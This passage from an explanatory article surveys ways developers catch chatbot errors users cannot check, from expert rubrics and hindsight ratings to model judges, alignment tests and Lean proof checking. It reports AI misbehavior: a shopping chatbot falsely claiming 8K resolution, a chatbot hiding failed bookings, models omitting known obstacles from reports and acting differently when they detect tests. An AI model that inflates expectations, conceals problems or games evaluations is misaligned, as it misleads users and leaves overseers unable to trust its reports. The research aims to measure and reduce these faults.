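How far a developer should trust an asker's rating therefore depends on what the rating is about.

| What the rating is about | How far to trust the asker |
|---|---|
| Whether the reply dealt with what they meant | More than anyone else |
| Whether they could follow it | More than an expert, though people can think they have understood when they haven't |
| Whether it suited their circumstances | A good deal, if they know which circumstances matter |
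| Whether it worked | A good deal, if the result is visible and the developer asks after it appears |
| Whether it was correct and complete | Only when they can check the answer |

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers all five rows. If a user presses thumbs-down and writes that the answer was too long, the developer can believe them. If they write that the dose was wrong, the developer should ask a pharmacist. After a thumbs-up, the developer still doesn't know whether anyone checked the dose.

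## How else can developers find errors that users cannot see?

When a user can't check an answer, as the man on warfarin couldn't check the dose, the developer needs another way to check it. It can pay an expert, ask the user again after he has followed the advice, or make the answer easier for him to check. It can also try to identify the users who knew the answer, train the chatbot only on questions that people can judge, or use another model to judge the answers. Most of these methods still need someone who can recognize a right answer.

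### Writing down what a good answer contains

A pharmacist would have caught the warfarin mistake at once. But if she just marks the reply as wrong, the developer learns only about that reply, and the next version of the chatbot will word its answer differently. A marking scheme, or rubric, lets the developer reuse what she knows. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench uses rubrics. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion sets out one specific expectation and carries positive or negative points, and either a person or a model can decide whether an answer meets it.

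For the man's question, a pharmacist might write something like this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding with warfarin | +10 |
| Tells him to ask a pharmacist or doctor about a safer painkiller | +5 |
| Is easy to follow | +3 |
| Says that he can take ibuprofen | −10 |

The reply he got earns 3 points and loses 10, for a total of −7 out of a possible 18. A grader doesn't need to know pharmacology to see that the reply never mentions bleeding. The rubric lists what the answer should include, so it helps graders catch omissions, which readers are especially likely to overlook.

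Writing a rubric takes longer than judging an answer, but it only has to be done once. If a pharmacist needs 30 minutes to write a rubric and 10 minutes to review each version's answer, the rubric saves time from the fourth version of the chatbot onward, provided that a model can do the grading reliably.

Limited coverage is a bigger problem. HealthBench has rubrics for thousands of medical conversations, but people often ask about combinations of drugs, illnesses and circumstances that it doesn't cover. A chatbot that does well on thousands of medical questions will probably do well on many others, but the developer can't use the rubrics to find out which of yesterday's answers to users were wrong.

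Experts also disagree about what a good answer is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement using research proposals in AI safety, a field with few settled answers. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues tested how well a preference held up by comparing it with the views of the two researchers in the other pair.

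Before the discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After it, agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

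A developer could copy all of this when it hires doctors or lawyers. The drawback is that the final set leaves out close calls, keeping only comparisons on which someone had a clear opinion. Drug doses are much more settled than research ideas, but even the three doctors in Hannover often disagreed about which answers contained errors.

### Asking again when the result is known

The woman with the broken air conditioner would have given a more useful rating a day later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such later ratings makes a chatbot more honest.

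In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer in an online shop. It can see the features of three products, and the customer can't. Suppose he needs a television with 8K resolution. The researchers score the outcome as follows:

- If he buys nothing, the score is 0.
- If he buys a television without 8K, the score is −1.
- If he buys one with 8K, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price he paid, so the best possible score is 1.

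A customer who rates the chatbot before his purchase arrives can only rate what he expects. If he thinks there is a probability p that the cheapest television has 8K, he expects a score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

When p is 0.5, he expects 0. If the chatbot assures him that the television has 8K and p rises to 0.9, he expects 0.8, whether or not the assurance is true. After delivery, his rating depends on the television's actual resolution, which the chatbot can't change. Training on early ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, while training on later ratings doesn't.

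Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on either immediate ratings or ratings given with hindsight. A larger Llama model played the customers and simulated the outcomes of their choices. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings said that two products had 8K resolution when none did. The model trained with hindsight correctly said that none had it.

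The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each type of chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought something had learned whether it met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
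| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with the true score for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. They may therefore become more informative when training does not reward a chatbot for inflating expectations.

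These people read prepared replies and spent no money of their own, and the truth was always one line in a table of features, which most advice doesn't have. The training also relied on simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that this is safe even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot's words can't influence those outcomes. That removes the incentive to mislead, but the simulator may still lack the information needed to catch an error. If it didn't account for the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the simulated patient's back would feel better and he would approve the advice.

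A developer could avoid that problem by asking real users a day or a month later. But only some would reply, and a man in the hospital with internal bleeding might not be one of them. Even if everyone replied, follow-up couldn't reveal harm that nobody connects with the answer. To detect the effect of the pill that would have cut one woman's risk of a stroke from 4% to 3%, a developer would need to follow about 5,300 women taking it and 5,300 not taking it for ten years, according to the formula used for the earlier sample sizes. The results would arrive after the developer had replaced the chatbot many times.

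### Helping people check for themselves

A developer can also make it easier for users to check an answer before they act on it. According to McVerry, the Penn State researchers who found that people trust conversational chatbots more also tested this. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and got a wrong answer, such as the claim that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

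Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Among the others, some had to press a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, some could choose to press it, and some had no way to check. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

Every answer in this experiment was wrong, so any loss of trust was an improvement. A button that made people suspicious of every answer would have looked just as good. To find out whether checking makes ratings more informative, the researchers would also have needed to show people right answers and see whether they still trusted those.

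Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six obscure questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Eighty-two people looked at ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 looked at them for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they looked. People checked less if they already trusted chatbots and more if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Those who suspected a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when its answer was wrong but worse when its answer was right.

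Visiting more websites didn't predict more correct answers either, though consulting another AI source did. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which search results were confusing, and took the wrong options from common misleading results. Someone who looks up warfarin in the leaflet that comes with his ibuprofen should be more likely to find the right answer.

Developers can also put a sign of reliability beside the answer, which takes the user no effort. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot in which a chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem, or gave a dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some answers were right, while others recommended watering the plant every day, or starting labetalol at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

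On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of the right answers at 3.78 and of the wrong ones at 3.63. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 54.5% of the time. That corresponds to a J of about 0.09, close to the toy model's 0.08 for a topic where 10% of raters can check the answer. Each topic had only one wrong answer, though, so other mistakes might have been easier to notice.

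Many participants also saw a label marking the chatbot's confidence in its answer as high or low. They rated answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and its effect was similar for right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues deliberately assigned the labels without regard to correctness, so their experiment doesn't show how useful accurate labels would be. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, accurate expressions of doubt helped. A label is useful if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right, but otherwise it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

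People also disagree about what such labels mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so a label intended to encourage checking would lead her to skip it.

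### Counting the ratings of people who could check

Some users already know enough to judge an answer, and a developer could try to give their ratings more weight. Even a crude filter for finding them would help. For the harder topic in the toy model, 100 out of 1,000 raters can check the answer. Suppose a filter keeps 80 of those 100, but also 180 of the 900 who can't. About 31% of the remaining raters can then check the answer, and the gap in approval between right and wrong answers grows from 8 points to about 25.

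The developer would need about 1,300 filtered ratings per version to notice a fall in accuracy from 60% to 40%. To get them, it would have to collect about 5,100 ratings, compared with 10,900 without the filter. The more pleasant style in the earlier example would no longer hide the fall, because it would raise approval by 1.4 points while the errors would lower it by 4.9.

All this depends on the filter, and the obvious choice, how familiar people say they are with the topic, may make things worse. Yazan and colleagues found that when the chatbot was wrong, participants who claimed more familiarity were more likely to agree with it and less likely to give the right answer. Confidence in their own final answer was a better sign, since more confident participants were more likely to be right when the chatbot was wrong. Participants reported their familiarity after reading the chatbot's reply,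 which may have made the topic seem familiar, so developers would do better to ask what people know before showing them the answer.

Better still, the developer could test raters by occasionally showing them answers that experts have already sorted into right and wrong, and give more weight to people who can tell the difference. Each subject would need its own test, since a lawyer who is good at spotting mistakes about leases may know nothing about warfarin. Records of what people did could also help, because a thumbs-up from a programmer who ran the code is better evidence than one from somebody who only read it. But someone who checks doesn't necessarily find the right answer, as the 82 people who looked at websites for every question showed.

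Even if a filter could perfectly pick out the expert users, they would probably ask different questions from everyone else. Pharmacists have little reason to ask whether someone on warfarin can take ibuprofen. If they ask about warfarin at all, their questions are probably harder and more technical, and the chatbot may answer those differently. Their ratings would therefore measure only how well it serves pharmacists. To find out whether it serves the man with the bad back, the developer would have to show pharmacists his question, which amounts to hiring expert reviewers.

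### Training on questions that people can check

A developer could also train a chatbot on ratings only where the raters can judge the answers, and rely on the chatbot to apply what it learns to other questions. Older experiments gave some reason for optimism about this.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model label examples, then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The weak model stood in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. To measure success, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the two models the stronger one recovered:

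(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, the strong model has recovered half the 30-point gap. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and encouraged it to keep its own answers where they differed from the labels, it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Reward models do this task, so the result was least encouraging for the use that matters most here.

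In 2024, Hase and colleagues studied a situation closer to the one developers face. They trained models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. These models often did nearly as well as models trained on hard questions.

More recently, Liang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models only on shopping advice and tested one of them on unrelated tasks. Its average score on a set of tests for made-up information improved from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight, but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. This is a modest improvement in a small model, but the shopping examples contained nothing about the subjects of the tests.

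*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations to train a model to judge which research would have more impact. The model's judgments were also accurate for papers from later years and from fields outside its training data. Citations resemble a rating given in hindsight, since they accumulate after other researchers have had time to use the work. But they measure influence rather than correctness, and scientists sometimes cite a mistaken paper many times before anyone refutes it, or cite it in order to refute it.

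All these experiments tested models on questions whose answers the researchers could look up or on outcomes they could count, so they can't show what a model does when no one can check it. Friedl and colleagues proved that even perfect ratings during training don't guarantee honest answers where the judges would be mistaken. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* gives an example of where this could matter, a future in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. A developer can reduce the risk by testing the chatbot on questions that experts can judge but users can't, though this again requires paying experts.

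### Letting a model judge

Developers can have a model read every answer a chatbot gives, which is more than any group of experts could read. If the model has a rubric, it may only have to check something simple, such as whether a reply mentions bleeding. Without a rubric, it has to rely on its own judgment, and the evidence on how well models judge answers is mixed.

Baig and colleagues asked models to pick the better research proposal in each of the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so even this result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored close to chance here, so skill at long tasks evidently didn't make them good at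 judging which research was worth doing.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. Users may make a similar mistake when they approve a reply because it directly addresses their question.

A model may also approve nearly everything unless someone tells it not to. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' and experts' verdicts on research proposals. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, under two sets of instructions.

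| | Standard instructions | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 100% | 74.4% |
| Weak proposals approved | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| J | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With standard instructions, the model's approval was even less informative than that of raters in the toy model's harder topic. The aggressive instructions made its verdicts much more informative, but it then rejected a quarter of the sound proposals. A developer needs some expert verdicts to compare the results with to know which instructions to use.

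Research proposals are an unusually hard test, since researchers often disagree about them. A model that can't choose between two proposals may still be very good at noticing a dangerous drug combination. But a developer should measure the model's J in each subject before relying on it, just as it should for users.

### Tests for faults that users never hear about

Some errors are hard to see because the chatbot doesn't report them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the new models for work such as writing investment memos from a client's files. Suppose one file won't open, and the model writes a polished memo without it and doesn't mention the problem. Even a client who knows a great deal about investing could approve the memo.

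A developer can test whether a model reports problems by creating one deliberately. For example, it can give the model a task with a broken file, then check whether the final report mentions it. Since the developer broke the file, it doesn't need an expert to tell it what went wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a collection of such tests, including some for whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them finishing a task. When OpenAI identifies a fault, it often writes a fixed set of tasks that provoke the fault, and runs them on later models to see whether it has become more common.

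These tests found a regression in November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the models. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". User ratings would have been a poor way to find this, since users can't object when a report omits an obstacle they don't know about. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to hide failed flight bookings because simulated users rated it more highly when it did.

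A fixed test finds only the faults people thought to test for, which is why the flattering version of GPT-4o passed. OpenAI therefore also looks for new problems in records of how its models behave in use, and has AI agents try to provoke misbehavior.

Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI found that models especially prone to reasoning about tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Still, the models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use. Like user ratings, the tests therefore seem more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misbehaves.

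### When nobody knows better than the model

Expert review works only while experts can still judge the model's work, and AI has begun to overtake them in some fields. Tests based on expert opinion have the same limit. If a model judged research proposals better than the researchers did, the benchmark by Baig and colleagues would mark its correct answers wrong wherever the researchers were mistaken. Debate is meant for such cases, but the decision is still made by a judge who knows less than the debaters.

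Mathematics has a better solution. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by one of its internal models that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space, a type of space with lengths and angles, maps some smaller closed subspace containing more than the zero point into itself. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

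Anthropic also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, describes rebuilding this version and running it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and what has already been proved. Tone and reputation therefore have no effect on the result, and people can rely on it without being better mathematicians than Claude.

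The checkers also settled a disagreement between experts. In 2023, Per Enflo and Charles Neville each released a paper arguing that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Enflo had built one of the first counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces, so a novice judging by track record might well have believed him. Claude's proof shows that both papers are wrong.

People still had to make sure that the computer had checked the right statement. A flawless proof about Banach spaces would have added little, because mathematicians had known the answer for those spaces since the 1980s. Go Check Yourself traced the definitions in the Lean version and confirmed that they described a Hilbert space. It also deleted the requirement that the smaller part be closed. The statement is false without that requirement, and the proof no longer worked. These checks take some expertise,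 but much less than finding the proof or judging it unaided.

Few everyday questions have anything like a proof checker. The man on warfarin is a partial exception, because pharmacists have lists of drugs that interact, and a program could look up every pair of drugs mentioned in a conversation. It would have flagged his ibuprofen, but it couldn't have told him whether his back pain was a sign of something serious. There is no such list for the runner who wants a training plan or the tenant deciding whether to sign a lease, and it isn't even clear how to state the right answer formally.
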